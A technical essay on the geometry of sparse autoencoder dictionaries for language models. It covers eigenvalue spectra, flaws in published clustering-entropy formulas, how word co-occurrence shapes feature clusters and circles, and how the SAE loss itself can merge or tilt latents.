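The reported compression is modest, with perhaps 18% of the variance along the 100 longest axes. The spectrum also isn't a direct measure of information, because $C$ counts every decoder vector equally, whether its latent fires on every page or once in a million tokens. Many latents point along a long axis, but the model doesn't necessarily store much of its information there.

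The slope also depends on the SAE. Peter and Søgaard's dictionaries come from an early layer, where the bottleneck account predicts a shallow slope, yet all three have steeper slopes than Gemma Scope's layer 12. Their SAEs differ from Gemma Scope's in design, sparsity and amount of training, and their fit may cover a different range of eigenvalues, so we can't tell which difference is responsible. Any of these differences could also affect a comparison between layers, so a fair test of the bottleneck account would hold width, L0 and training constant and vary only the layer.

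A steep spectrum could also come from a minority of latents. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that SAEs reliably recover features that span the full space, but not features confined to a low-rank part of it. If a middle-layer dictionary had more latents crowded into a low-rank part, its slope would be steeper, and those latents might individually be poor estimates of the model's features. Computing separate spectra for reliable and unreliable latents would show whether this happens in Gemma Scope.

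### Features and activations

If the middle layers compress information, the activations there should have an uneven spectrum too. In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues reported that the power law was much less prominent in activations than in decoder vectors. The later version adds a plot of the activation spectra, which decay much more slowly than the decoder spectra. They leave the explanation to further work.

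This result is puzzling because other evidence suggests that activations are far from round. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that the outputs of attention layers, which feed into the residual stream, have a low-rank structure. *Into the Rabbit Hull* proposes that uneven activations cause the uneven dictionary. An SAE that minimises squared error can reduce that error most in directions where the activations vary most, so it may assign more latents to them.

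We would also expect steeper activation spectra from the way the two covariance matrices are built. If latents fire independently and the SAE reconstructs well, the covariance of the activations is roughly

$$\text{Cov}(x) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{Var}(f_i)\, d_i d_i^\top, \qquad \text{while} \qquad C \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i d_i^\top$$

when the mean decoder vector is small. Both are sums of the same terms, but the activations give more weight to latents that fire often and strongly. These weights are very unequal. When Peter and Søgaard ranked latents by their mean squared activation, they found slopes between −1.03 and −1.27 over the middle of the range. If the strongest latents had perpendicular decoder vectors, the activation spectrum would have about the same slopes, which are much steeper than those of the dictionaries themselves.

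The dictionary does not have to reproduce the activation spectrum, however. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for an extreme case, in which every activation lies along a single direction $v$. One latent pointing along $v$ can rebuild all the positive activations. So can a pair with decoder vectors

$$d_\pm = \cos\theta\; v \pm \sin\theta\; u$$

where $u$ is any unit vector perpendicular to $v$. When both fire equally, their $u$ parts cancel and only $v$ remains. With $\theta$ close to 90 degrees, both vectors are almost perpendicular to the only direction in which the activations vary. Infinitely many dictionaries therefore reconstruct these activations perfectly, and their spectra can differ completely. In practice, the sparsity penalty would usually favour the single latent, which would account for all the variance in the activations and for only one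 vector in the dictionary.

This argument can explain a dictionary that is rounder than the activations. Li and colleagues found the opposite, perhaps mainly because of how they measured roundness. A slope fitted to the first 100 eigenvalues is not very sensitive to one or two enormous ones. If the first eigenvalue were 1,000 times as large as each of the other 99, it would hold 91% of their combined variance, but the fitted slope would be only −0.29. By this measure, such activations would seem flatter than the dictionary at layer 12. The line would also fit badly, which might look like "weaker power law behavior".

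The choice of activations could also matter. Li and colleagues do not say which tokens they used or whether they rescaled the activation vectors. Leaving out the marker at the start of each text, or scaling all vectors to equal length, would reduce the influence of unusually large activations. Reporting the share of variance along the first few axes for both the activations and the decoder vectors would largely settle whether the activations are rounder or just uneven in a different way.

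### Clustering entropy

Because the eigenvalues can't distinguish a smooth cloud from a clumpy one, Li and colleagues also estimated the cloud's entropy. For a distribution with density $f$, the entropy is

$$H = -\int f(x)\log f(x)\,dx$$

which is high when the points spread over a large volume and low when they crowd together. Its unit is the nat if the logarithm is the natural one. The calculation uses only the $p = 100$ longest axes.

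Nobody knows the density of the decoder vectors, so they estimated it from the distance $r_i$ between each point and its $k$-th nearest neighbour. A ball of radius $r_i$ around point $i$ has volume $V_p r_i^p$, where $V_p$ is the volume of a ball of radius one. It contains about $k$ of the other $m-1$ points, so the density there is about $k / \big((m-1)V_p r_i^p\big)$. Averaging minus the logarithm of this density over all points, with a small correction, gives the Kozachenko–Leonenko estimator. Berrett, Samworth and Yuan (2016), in *Efficient multivariate entropy estimation via k-nearest neighbour distances*, state it in a form equivalent to

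$$\hat H = \frac{p}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log r_i + \log V_p + \log(m-1) - \psi(k)$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm.

Among all distributions with a given covariance matrix, the Gaussian has the highest entropy:

$$H_{\text{gauss}} = \frac{p}{2}\big(1+\log 2\pi\big) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{p}\log\lambda_j$$

To see why it is the maximum, let $g$ be the Gaussian density with the same mean and covariance as $f$. Since $\log g$ is a quadratic function, its average is the same under $f$ and $g$, and so

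$$H_{\text{gauss}} - H = \int f(x)\log\frac{f(x)}{g(x)}\,dx \;\ge\; 0$$

Li and colleagues call this difference the clustering entropy. It is zero for any Gaussian cloud, round or elongated, and increases as points gather into clumps. However, other departures from a Gaussian also raise it. For example, if some latents lie mostly within the 100 longest axes and others mostly outside them, the projected cloud will have a dense centre and long tails, even without clusters of related concepts.

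### Problems with the published formulas

The Gaussian formula in the paper lacks the factor of ½ before the sum of the log eigenvalues. If we double the length of every vector, both entropies should rise by $100 \log 2$, or about 69 nats, and the clustering entropy should stay the same. With the published formula, the Gaussian entropy rises by 139 nats, so the clustering entropy depends on the unit of length.

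The nearest-neighbour formula also lacks the term $\log V_p$, which is about −91 nats in 100 dimensions. Leaving it out shifts the clustering entropy by the same amount at every layer, so the differences between layers don't change. The missing ½ does affect those differences, because the sum of the log eigenvalues varies by layer. Together, the two omissions would give an unclustered Gaussian cloud with layer 12's fitted spectrum a clustering entropy of roughly −400 nats. The true value is 0, and clustering entropy can't be negative.

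The text also contradicts itself. It describes the cloud as strongly clustered, "particulary in the middle layers", but according to the caption of the corresponding figure, those layers have *reduced* clustering entropy, which by the paper's own definition means less clustering. Both formulas and the contradiction appear in the October 2024 version, the later arXiv version and the journal version. The revised text adds that the strong clustering "aligns with" the reduced clustering entropy, so Li and colleagues seem not to have noticed the conflict.

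The figure may show the entropy of the cloud itself, which does fall as points cluster. It may show the clustering entropy as defined, in which case the middle layers are the least clustered. Or it may show the difference with the sign reversed, computed with the published formulas. Then the missing ½ alone would produce a dip in the middle layers, even if none of the clouds had any clusters, because the sum of the log eigenvalues peaks there. Rerunning the project code that Li and colleagues released would be the most direct way to find out whether the formulas are misprints and which quantity the figure shows. Until then, the figure is not good evidence that the middle layers are either more or less clustered.

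Li and colleagues measure the cloud's volume by the sum of the log eigenvalues, which is the logarithm of the covariance matrix's determinant. That sum peaks where they suspect compression, although one might expect compression to reduce the volume. The reason is probably that they keep only 100 axes. A steeper spectrum moves variance from the discarded axes to the ones they keep, which increases the volume within those 100 dimensions even as the volume of the full cloud shrinks.

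### Nearest neighbours in 100 dimensions

The estimate would be unreliable even with the correct formulas. The method assumes the density is nearly constant between a point and its nearest neighbour. This assumption fails in high dimensions because even the nearest neighbour is far away. For 16,384 points from a round Gaussian in 100 dimensions, the distance from a typical point to its nearest neighbour is about three quarters of the distance between two random points. The ball around each point therefore covers a large part of the cloud, and with $k = 1$ the estimated entropy is about 14 nats too high.

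More data would hardly help. Berrett and colleagues show that the leading term of the bias shrinks in proportion to $m^{-2/p}$, and *On the Kozachenko-Leonenko entropy estimator* (2016) also expands the bias in powers of this quantity. With $p = 100$, ten times as many points would reduce the leading term by less than 5%, and halving it would take $2^{50}$ times as many. Berrett and colleagues find that the standard estimator is typically efficient only in three dimensions or fewer. Their improved version works in any dimension by averaging over several values of $k$ so that the biases cancel, but in 100 dimensions their theorem requires the density to have about 50 derivatives.

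This bias depends on the shape of the cloud, so it can differ between layers and affect the comparison between them. *A non-parametric k-nearest neighbour entropy estimator* (Lombardi and Pant, 2015) presents an alternative designed for three situations that cause trouble for the classical method: many dimensions, strong dependence between variables, and very different variances along different axes. The cloud certainly has many dimensions, and its variances differ more between axes at layer 12 than at layer 0. For Gaussian clouds with the fitted slopes, the error is a few nats larger at layer 12. The 95% confidence intervals in the published figure would not normally include such an error, since they describe random variation around the estimate.

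A simple control would remove much of the problem. For each layer, researchers could draw 16,384 points from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the decoder vectors, apply the same nearest-neighbour estimate to them, and use the result in place of the theoretical maximum. Both estimates would have similar errors, which would mostly cancel in the difference.

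## Can correlations in the data explain the structure?

Superposition explains why a model's feature directions are not all perpendicular, but not why particular features are close together. Correlations in the training text could explain this. If features that occur together can share directions with little harm, or even reinforce each other, training should place them near each other. Experiments on small networks support this account for clusters and circles, but it explains much less about the overall shape of the feature cloud.

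### What superposition leaves open

In Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024), Jake Mendel imagines using a perfect SAE to describe a model's activation space to someone else. He describes every feature in words, lists the inputs that activate it, and says that any set of nearly perpendicular directions can represent the features. The listener could build a copy in which the right features activate on the right text. Mendel argues that the copy would still contain less information than the original, and be less usable by the model, because the positions of the feature vectors matter. Sending the decoder matrix would fix the copy, but it wouldn't count as an explanation, since nobody understands what the matrix contains.

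The clearest evidence is that language models place the days of the week on a circle in calendar order. A shortage of dimensions would not explain that order, though it might push the seven features into a shared plane. Mendel suspected that such structure is everywhere and that researchers found circles first because they are easy to see.

One of the researchers who found the circles replied in the comments below the post that they had plotted 500 clusters of GPT-2 Small latents and looked at about 2,000 clusters from Mistral 7B. In Mistral, only the days and the months looked clearly interesting. This counts against Mendel's suspicion, although someone judging flat plots by eye could easily miss a shape with more dimensions.

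Adam Scherlis later endorsed the post but objected to Mendel's suggestion that a more careful description might include the correlations between features. Scherlis replied that the full set of correlations is nearly equivalent to the vectors themselves. That is true if "correlations" means cosines, which determine the vectors up to a rotation. Correlations in when features *fire* determine the geometry only if some rule makes features that fire together point in similar directions. Superposition alone does not provide such a rule, so the question is whether training produces one.

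### When interference helps

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, looked for such a rule in a setting where they knew the true features. They took WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and kept the 10,000 most frequent words after discarding very common ones such as prepositions. Each sample is a vector $f$ of 10,000 zeros and ones that shows which of these words appear anywhere in 20 consecutive records (lines or paragraphs), but not their order or how often they appear.

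An autoencoder compresses $f$ into a vector $Wf$ with only $m$ entries, then reconstructs $f$ as $\hat f = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W f + b)$. Column $w_i$ of $W$ is the direction for word $i$. This autoencoder stands in for the language model, not the SAE. It has fewer dimensions than features, so it has to use superposition, and the arrangement of its word vectors is the structure to be explained.

The reconstruction of a single word has two parts besides the bias:

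$$\hat f_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\underbrace{\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j}_{\text{interference}} + b_i\Big)$$

Elhage and colleagues treat interference as noise. The network keeps the signal close to 1 and uses a negative bias so that the ReLU erases the noise. This works well if word $i$ is independent of the other words. But "December" makes "Christmas" more likely, so a positive dot product between their vectors adds evidence that "Christmas" is present.

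The benefit is easiest to calculate without the ReLU. For a linear autoencoder, the best $W^\top W$ is a projection $P$ onto the $m$ directions in which the samples vary most. Suppose we measure $f$ from its mean, and the samples vary in only $m$ directions, so that their covariance matrix has rank $m$. The projection then leaves every sample unchanged, $f = Pf$, and the interference on word $i$ is

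$$\sum_{j\neq i}P_{ij}\,f_j = f_i - P_{ii}f_i = (1-P_{ii})\,f_i$$

If four words always appear together, the network can give all four vectors the same direction and a length of ½, so every dot product is ¼. When the words are present, each receives a full signal of 1, with ¼ from itself and ¾ from the other three. The squared lengths of the four vectors add up to 1, whereas four separate words would need a total of 4 for each to have a full signal.

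The same saving occurs in the whole network. Weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all weights slightly during training, favours solutions with a small total squared weight:

$$\lVert W\rVert_F^2 = \sum_i \lVert w_i\rVert^2 = \text{tr}(W^\top W)$$

A projection onto $m$ dimensions has $m$ eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, so its trace is $m$. Filtering requires $\lVert w_i\rVert^2\approx 1$ for every word it represents, so these squared norms sum to about the number of words. With 200 dimensions, the total is 200 for the projection and up to about 10,000 for filtering.

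A tight bottleneck also makes filtering harder. Random unit vectors in 200 dimensions have cosines of about $1/\sqrt{200}$. If 200 other words appear in a sample, their random contributions add up to an error about as large as the signal. Using the correlations avoids much of this error.

Real text is only approximately low-rank, so some harmful interference remains. Prieto and colleagues found that their networks used both strategies at once. The reconstruction of "Beatles" was close to zero when it was the only word in the input, but much better in real samples. The other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples that contained "Beatles". When a similar context appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false positive.

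### Clusters, circles and opposite pairs

With 200 dimensions, the word vectors formed distinct clusters for categories such as verbs, proper names and sports. The science cluster had separate areas for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. With 800 dimensions the clusters were weaker, but they came back with weight decay, as the weight-norm argument predicts. However, the evidence consists of two-dimensional maps, and Prieto and colleagues give no numerical score for how clustered the vectors are. They checked the clusters with two other mapping methods and found similar clusters in a second corpus, OpenWebText.

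They also tested the two strategies on 12 artificial months. Each sample has a time of year, and the closer a month is to that time, the more likely it is to be present. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the months in a circle, as a linear network does. From six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs, where each month pushes its partner's value below zero and the ReLU sets that value to zero. Six dimensions fit exactly six such pairs, which probably explains why the switch happens there. With 12 dimensions, every month had its own perpendicular direction.

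The correlations were the same in all of these networks, so the geometry depends on the available space as well as the correlations. The example is also much less sparse than an SAE's code. With the default settings that Prieto and colleagues list, a typical sample contains about four of the 12 months.

In the Wikipedia data, the months still formed a circle in a network with 1,000 dimensions. As Prieto and colleagues added dimensions, the months became nearly perpendicular to one another, while the first ten Roman numerals stayed in an ordered arrangement. They suggest that frequent words receive more of the network's capacity. One network can therefore contain some groups whose arrangement reflects correlations in the text and others whose arrangement no longer does.

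Correlations alone did not account for how the larger networks represented most words. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout explained at least half of a word's variance only for the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words needed the ReLU to reach that threshold. More than half of the vocabulary remained below it, yet even poorly reconstructed words formed sensible clusters. A rare medical term can lie among other medical terms because the network represents little about it except that medical words are nearby. Sensible clusters in a dictionary are therefore weak evidence that a model represents each concept in them accurately.

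### From word counts to language models

Prieto and colleagues also trained a small transformer, the kind of network that language models use, and it too developed clusters and a circle of months. But they trained it to predict which words had already appeared in the text, not the next word, so its task was nearly the same as the autoencoder's. They did not test a pretrained language model or train an SAE, so the idea that the clusters in real language models have the same origin is an inference from the similar geometry.

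Research on word embeddings provides evidence from larger models. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from an approximate rule for these embeddings:

$$w_i\cdot w_j \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

The right-hand side is again the pointwise mutual information, where $P_{ij}$ is now the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear near each other. Mendel's listener would need this kind of rule, because it converts co-occurrence into dot products.

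The rule explains the circle of months if the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the time between them. Moving every month forward by one then leaves the table of co-occurrences unchanged, and the principal axes of such a table are sine and cosine waves. The strongest pair of waves completes one cycle per year, so plotting the months on these two axes gives a circle in calendar order. The predicted shapes also matched the internal representations of large language models, although the proof covers only word embeddings. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the argument to other symmetries and uses it to explain why language models place celestial objects on a sphere.

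When Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of two months from their Wikipedia counts, 1,000-dimensional embeddings still placed the months in a circle in the right order. Words like "ski" and "beach" occur with different months, and this provides enough information about the seasons to restore the circle. Two features can thus have similar directions because they occur with the same *other* features. This could be one reason why co-occurrence only loosely predicts the cosine similarity of two latents.

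A similar calculation produces hierarchies. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found that words co-occur more often the closer they are in WordNet, a database of relations such as "an owl is a bird". Suppose the normalised co-occurrence of flower, tree, bird and fish is 1 for each word with itself, 0.5 within plants or within animals, and 0.2 between the two groups. The axis that separates plants from animals has an eigenvalue of $1 + 0.5 - 2(0.2) = 1.1$, while the axes that separate flower from tree and bird from fish each have an eigenvalue of $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. The broader division has the larger eigenvalue whenever co-occurrence falls with distance in the hierarchy.

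Nava and Wyart confirmed this order in word embeddings and in the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score possible next words. The match with Gemma is good evidence that co-occurrence shapes a real model's geometry, but a controlled experiment would require retraining the model on text with different co-occurrences.

### Structure without correlations

Circles and maps can also arise when no features are correlated. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the compass direction from one American city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities had a special association in the data. The network still learned a map, because coordinates are useful for the task. When the researchers kept only the directions that encoded the coordinates, accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. When they removed those directions, it fell to 22%. They also found that a network trained on modular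 addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, used a circle in the same way.

A circle of weekdays in a language model could therefore arise from how often the days occur together, from its use in calculating with them, or from both. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a shape matches the features' co-occurrence. This check would not settle the question for weekdays, because both explanations predict the same order.

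Superposition can also divide features into groups without any help from the data. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, illustrate this with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, while heads and tails are opposite vectors on a line perpendicular to it. To measure how much space each feature uses, they take its fractional dimensionality from Elhage and colleagues:

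$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^4}{\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)^2}$$

$D_i$ is 1 for a feature that is perpendicular to all others. Each of the three features in the triangle has $D_i = 2/3$, and each of the two features pointing in opposite directions has $D_i = 1/2$. The total is $3\times\tfrac23 + 2\times\tfrac12 = 3$, so the features use all the available dimensions.

Their main theorem is that whenever the total reaches this maximum, each feature vector lies in a single eigenspace of the matrix $WW^\top$. An eigenspace is a set of directions with the same eigenvalue, and the different eigenspaces of this matrix are perpendicular. The features therefore fall into groups that do not interfere with each other, and the vectors in each group spread evenly over their own subspace. In 3,200 runs of Elhage and colleagues' toy model, each with 1,024 features, the networks came close to the maximum. The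 features fit the theorem less closely when they were very sparse, which is the case most like language. Ivanov and colleagues have verified only in toy models that networks reach the maximum.

The features in these runs were independent and equally important, so the theorem doesn't determine which of them will share a group. In a real model, correlations could determine this. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from ten random seeds and compared their tables of cosines. With 30 features in 10 dimensions, the average correlation between tables was 0.17 when the inputs were uncorrelated, 0.26 when they were correlated in pairs, and 0.88 when all of them were correlated. Strong correlations therefore largely determine which features become neighbours, a choice that is mostly arbitrary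 when the inputs are uncorrelated.

### Crystals, lobes and the whole cloud

Co-occurrence can produce parallelograms, at least among words. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* derives them from a model in which yes-or-no attributes, such as male or royal, control which words occur together. Each word's vector is then the sum of its attributes' contributions, which gives exact parallelograms. The noise that Li and colleagues found among decoder vectors does not refute this explanation, because a dictionary can represent the attributes instead of the words.

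The account explains lobes better. It predicts that latents active in the same kind of document will have related directions, and that broad divisions will be more prominent than narrow ones. The split between code and English prose fits both predictions. The co-occurrence windows are also similar. Li and colleagues counted latents in blocks of 256 tokens, and Prieto and colleagues counted words over 20 records. But the lobes match the geometry only moderately well, and some of the match could come from the SAE's encoder.

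Counting how often latents fire together over short windows of text can miss the relation. The researcher who replied to Mendel's post found the circles by grouping latents by cosine similarity, but found no interesting clusters when grouping them by how often they fired together, using the Jaccard measure. The team may have counted firings on single tokens, and latents for different weekdays rarely fire on the same token.

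The purely linear solution does not produce the power law. In this solution, $W^\top W$ is a projection with $m$ eigenvalues equal to 1. The matrix $WW^\top$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues, so it is the identity, and the word vectors have the same total squared length along every axis. The spectrum is therefore flat, even flatter than that of a random cloud, however strongly the words cluster.

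Scaling every vector to length one can change this. Suppose one group of 100 words always appears together, and so does a separate group of four. The linear solution can give each group one axis and a total squared length of 1. After rescaling, the total squared length is 100 for the first group and 4 for the second. The spectrum then reflects the sizes of the groups, and it would follow a power law if the sizes did. Prieto and colleagues do not report the spectrum of their word vectors, but it would be easy to compute.

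Word-embedding theories allow uneven spectra, because the embeddings inherit the eigenvalues of the co-occurrence table, but they predict different shapes. For a single circle such as the months, the eigenvalues in Karkada and colleagues' formula fall roughly as the inverse square of the frequency. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, the eigenvalues are approximately log-normal when the attributes differ enough in strength. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) derives a power law with an exponent above 1 from token frequencies. Researchers have measured exponents between 0.24 and 0.72 in Gemma's dictionaries, so none of these results predicts them.

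The theorem by Ivanov and colleagues fits a smooth power law even less well. In such a spectrum every eigenvalue is different, so each eigenspace is a single line. In a network at full capacity, any two vectors would then have to be parallel, opposite or perpendicular. Many pairs of real decoder vectors meet at other angles, so a dictionary with a smoothly falling spectrum can't be at full capacity in the theorem's sense.

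These theories also don't explain why the spectrum is steepest in the middle layers, since word co-occurrences are the same at every layer. But the model's features could be more correlated in the middle layers. When Prieto and colleagues made their samples longer, each contained more words, yet fewer principal components were needed to explain 95% of the variance. If features in Gemma's middle layers depend on longer stretches of text than those near the input and output, they might be more strongly correlated and produce a steeper spectrum. Nobody has tested this. One could start by measuring the correlations between latents' activations at each layer and checking whether they are strongest where the slope is steepest.

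### The model's features or the dictionary's latents

Correlated text could affect a dictionary in two ways, possibly at once. The language model could give related features similar directions, which the SAE then recovers. The SAE could also mix correlated features into the same latents, as *Sparse but Wrong* found in toy models.

The weight-norm argument applies more naturally to the model than to the dictionary. It depends on the network reducing its weight norm by using shorter vectors, but a Gemma Scope SAE can't shorten its decoder vectors because they all have length one. If this mechanism produced the clusters, it most likely did so during Gemma's training.

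Researchers can also build the structure into the dictionary. In toy embeddings of family relations, relations of the same kind have much higher cosines with each other than with other relations, so a table of the cosines sorted by kind has blocks of high values along its diagonal. One proposal is to turn such blocks into a prior, which specifies how likely different codes are. The prior could be a Gaussian whose covariance matrix has the same blocks, with a penalty on codes that are unlikely under it. If the correlation within a block is 0.5 and each latent has a variance of 1, the penalty for two latents in the block that are both active at strength 1 is a third lower than it would be for independent latents. This might help an SAE separate correlated features correctly. But the prior itself encourages blocks, so finding them in the resulting dictionary would be poor evidence that the model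 has them.

A better test would use the bag-of-words network, which Prieto and colleagues propose as a benchmark for SAEs. Its true directions are the columns of $W$. Researchers could train an SAE on the compressed vectors $Wf$ and compare the cosines between its decoder vectors with the cosines between the matching columns. If the decoder vectors were more tightly clustered than the columns, the extra clustering would have come from the SAE.

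## How much of the structure does the training objective create?

An SAE can place latents close together even if the model's own features are all perpendicular. The training loss penalizes two active latents more than one, so the SAE can lower its loss by combining features that occur together into a single decoder vector. Latents that share one of those features then point in similar directions.

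### A cluster made from perpendicular features

Suppose a model represents "animal" as a direction $a$, and adds $b_1$ if the animal is a dog or $b_2$ if it is a cat. The three vectors are perpendicular and have length one. The activation for a dog is then $a + b_1$. With separate latents for $a$ and $b_1$, both are active at strength 1, and the L1 penalty is proportional to 2. A single latent along $(a+b_1)/\sqrt{2}$ reconstructs the same activation at strength $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is proportional to only 1.41. The same saving is available for cats, but the two merged vectors both contain $a$:

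$$\frac{a+b_1}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{a+b_2}{\sqrt2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

Ten species would give ten latents at 60 degrees to one another, a very tight cluster in 2,304 dimensions, where random directions are almost perpendicular. If the animal part has strength $s$ and the species part has strength $t$, merging them into one latent lowers the penalty from $s+t$ to $\sqrt{s^2+t^2}$, and the cosine between any two latents in the cluster is $s^2/(s^2+t^2)$.

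The example assumes an L1 penalty, decoder vectors of length one and enough latents for every species. Dorrell (2026) shows in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* that including the vector's length in the penalty, as Templeton and colleagues did, gives the same optimal solutions as fixing the length at one, up to rescaling. Gemma Scope's penalty on the number of active latents also favors merging, because one latent is active instead of two. Merging requires the decoder vectors to change, so it can't happen when they are frozen at their random starting values.

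If the dictionary has room for only one animal latent, and dogs and cats are equally common, the best direction for it is $a + (b_1+b_2)/2$, which has a cosine of 0.87 with each of the two species latents that would replace it in a wider dictionary. This fits the splits that Bricken and colleagues observed, in which the specific latents had decoder vectors similar to the broad latent's. Width matters more when features combine freely. Ten colours and ten shapes need only 20 latents if each colour and each shape has its own, but 100 if each combination does, so a narrow dictionary may have to represent colour and shape separately.

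Merging can also lengthen the whole cloud along broad categories. A dictionary of separate features contains $a$ once, but each merged species latent has half its squared length along $a$, so 300 of them would have a total squared length of 150 along that axis. The average total per axis in a dictionary of 16,384 latents is about 7, and the line fitted to Gemma's layer 12 spectrum gives about 145 for the longest axis. A few hundred latents with a strong common part would therefore be enough to produce an axis that long, but the spectrum alone does not show whether Gemma's long axes arose this way.

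### Why broad and narrow latents do not coexist

Dorrell derives conditions that a dictionary and code must meet if no small change to them can lower the sum of reconstruction error and an L1 penalty. The derivation assumes nothing about how the activations arose. One condition relates the angle between two decoder vectors to one latent's values while the other is off.

We can derive the condition for a pair of latents by shifting a small part of latent $i$'s contribution to the reconstruction onto latent $j$. Let $c$ be the cosine between their decoder vectors and $\bar f_j$ the average activation of $j$ over all tokens.

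1. Add $\varepsilon d_i$ to the decoder vector of $j$, where $\varepsilon$ is small. Latent $i$ can now fire less strongly by $\varepsilon f_j(x)$ without changing the reconstruction, which saves $\varepsilon \bar f_j$ on average.
2. The new decoder vector is longer by a factor of about $1+\varepsilon c$. Scaling it back to length one raises the activation of $j$ by the same factor, which costs $\varepsilon c \bar f_j$.
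3. If $j$ sometimes fires while $i$ is off, the activation of $i$ would become negative there, which the SAE does not allow. Let $M_{ij}$ be the largest activation of $j$ on any such token. Raising $i$ by $\varepsilon M_{ij}$ on every token solves the problem, and the decoder bias can cancel the constant. This costs $\varepsilon M_{ij}$.

The change lowers the loss unless

$$1 - \cos(d_i,d_j) \;\le\; \frac{M_{ij}}{\bar f_j}$$

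Dorrell's full condition covers all latents at once. For each latent $i$, the list of values $1-\cos(d_i,d_j)$ over all latents $j$ must be a weighted average of the lists $f_j(x)/\bar f_j$, with one list for each token $x$ where $i$ is off.

Suppose that $i$ fires on every dog and $j$ fires only on labradors. Then $j$ never fires while $i$ is off, so $M_{ij}$ is zero. The inequality then requires a cosine of 1, so two latents with different directions can't satisfy it. In the animal example, moving a share $\varepsilon$ of $a$ into the dog latent gives a total activation of $(1-\varepsilon)+\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}$. The total falls from 2 to 1.62 when half of $a$ has moved, and to 1.41 when all of it has moved and the animal latent no longer fires on dogs.

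One stable solution for the SAE is splitting, in which every breed gets its own latent and no latent fires on dogs in general. Another is absorption, in which the general dog latent remains but fires only on dogs whose breed has no latent. Dorrell describes absorption as splitting with one extra category, "none of the others". In an example Dorrell takes from Chanin and colleagues (2024), a latent for words starting with S does not fire on "short", because "short" has its own latent. In the animal example, absorption gives decoder vectors along $a$ and $(a+b_1)/\sqrt2$, with a cosine of 0.71, although the model's directions for animal and dog are perpendicular.

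The condition rules out only strict hierarchies. Suppose the labrador latent fires on one token in 400, always at the same strength. If it fires on even one token without the dog latent, the right-hand side becomes 400, while the left-hand side can never exceed 2. Such a pair can be stable against small changes, although a solution with merged latents might still have a lower loss.

If a dictionary has a latent for dogs but none for labradors, the dog latent in an optimal SAE has to tilt towards the labrador direction, even if the model's own directions for the two concepts are perpendicular. Leaving the labrador direction entirely in the reconstruction error would not be optimal. The direction of a broad latent therefore depends on which narrower concepts have latents of their own.

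### Can merging explain the lobes?

The lobes that Li and colleagues found are far looser than the animal cluster, but a weaker form of merging could produce them. Suppose that every token of code activates a broad feature $a$ along with $K$ specific ones, all perpendicular and equally strong. The specific latents can share the broad feature among themselves, each adding $a/K$ to its decoder vector. This raises the total activation of those latents from $K$ to

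$$K\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{K^2}} \approx K + \frac{1}{2K}$$

For $K = 40$, close to the average number of active latents in the SAE that Li and colleagues used, spreading out the broad feature in this way adds about 0.01 to the sparsity penalty, compared with 1 if the feature had a separate latent.

Each specific latent then has a component of about 1/40 along $a$, and two code latents have an average cosine of only about 0.0006. If prose also has a broad feature, divided among the prose latents in the same way, and the specific features have random directions in 2,304 dimensions, a classifier given both broad directions would correctly label about 80% of latents as code or prose. Li and colleagues seem to have reached a similar accuracy with logistic regression.

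The agreement is partly luck, because the calculation uses convenient numbers. In a real dictionary, many latents fire in both code and prose, and the number of active latents varies from token to token, so a fixed share of $a$ would reconstruct it imperfectly. Still, the calculation shows that the objective could produce a match as strong as the observed one even if the model's specific code features were not near one another. The model would still need to have the broad code feature, and the lobes would reflect that feature.

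### Opposite pairs

The objective can also create latents that point in opposite directions. Dorrell discusses a finding by Sun and colleagues (2025), who studied latents active on 10 to 50% of tokens in SAEs on Gemma 2's residual stream. In SAEs that allow only positive activations, as many do, these latents formed pairs with opposite decoder vectors. The pairs disappeared when the researchers allowed negative activations.

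Dorrell explains this by solving the case in which activations vary along a single line. An optimal SAE then needs at most two active latents. When the penalty is weak, it is proportional to the total distance between the data points and the decoder bias, which is smallest when the bias is at the median. If more than half of the points share the lowest value, the median is that value, and a single latent can represent everything above it. Otherwise, points lie on both sides of the median, and each side needs its own latent. Neither latent can then be active on more than half of the tokens, which fits the upper limit of 50% in Gemma.

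An opposite pair of this kind may therefore come from a single quantity in the model that varies in both directions, rather than from two opposed concepts. Such pairs contribute little to the overall shape of the cloud, since each adds only 2 to the total squared length along its axis.

### What happens in a very wide dictionary?

If there is no limit on width, merging does not require a hierarchy. Suppose an SAE reconstructs part of an activation as $\sum_i f_i d_i$, using decoder vectors of length one. By the triangle inequality,

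$$\Big\lVert \sum_i f_i d_i \Big\rVert \;\le\; \sum_i f_i$$

with equality only if all the active decoder vectors point the same way. A single latent along the sum would therefore give the same reconstruction at a lower cost. This is true even for two independent features that happen to coincide on one token.

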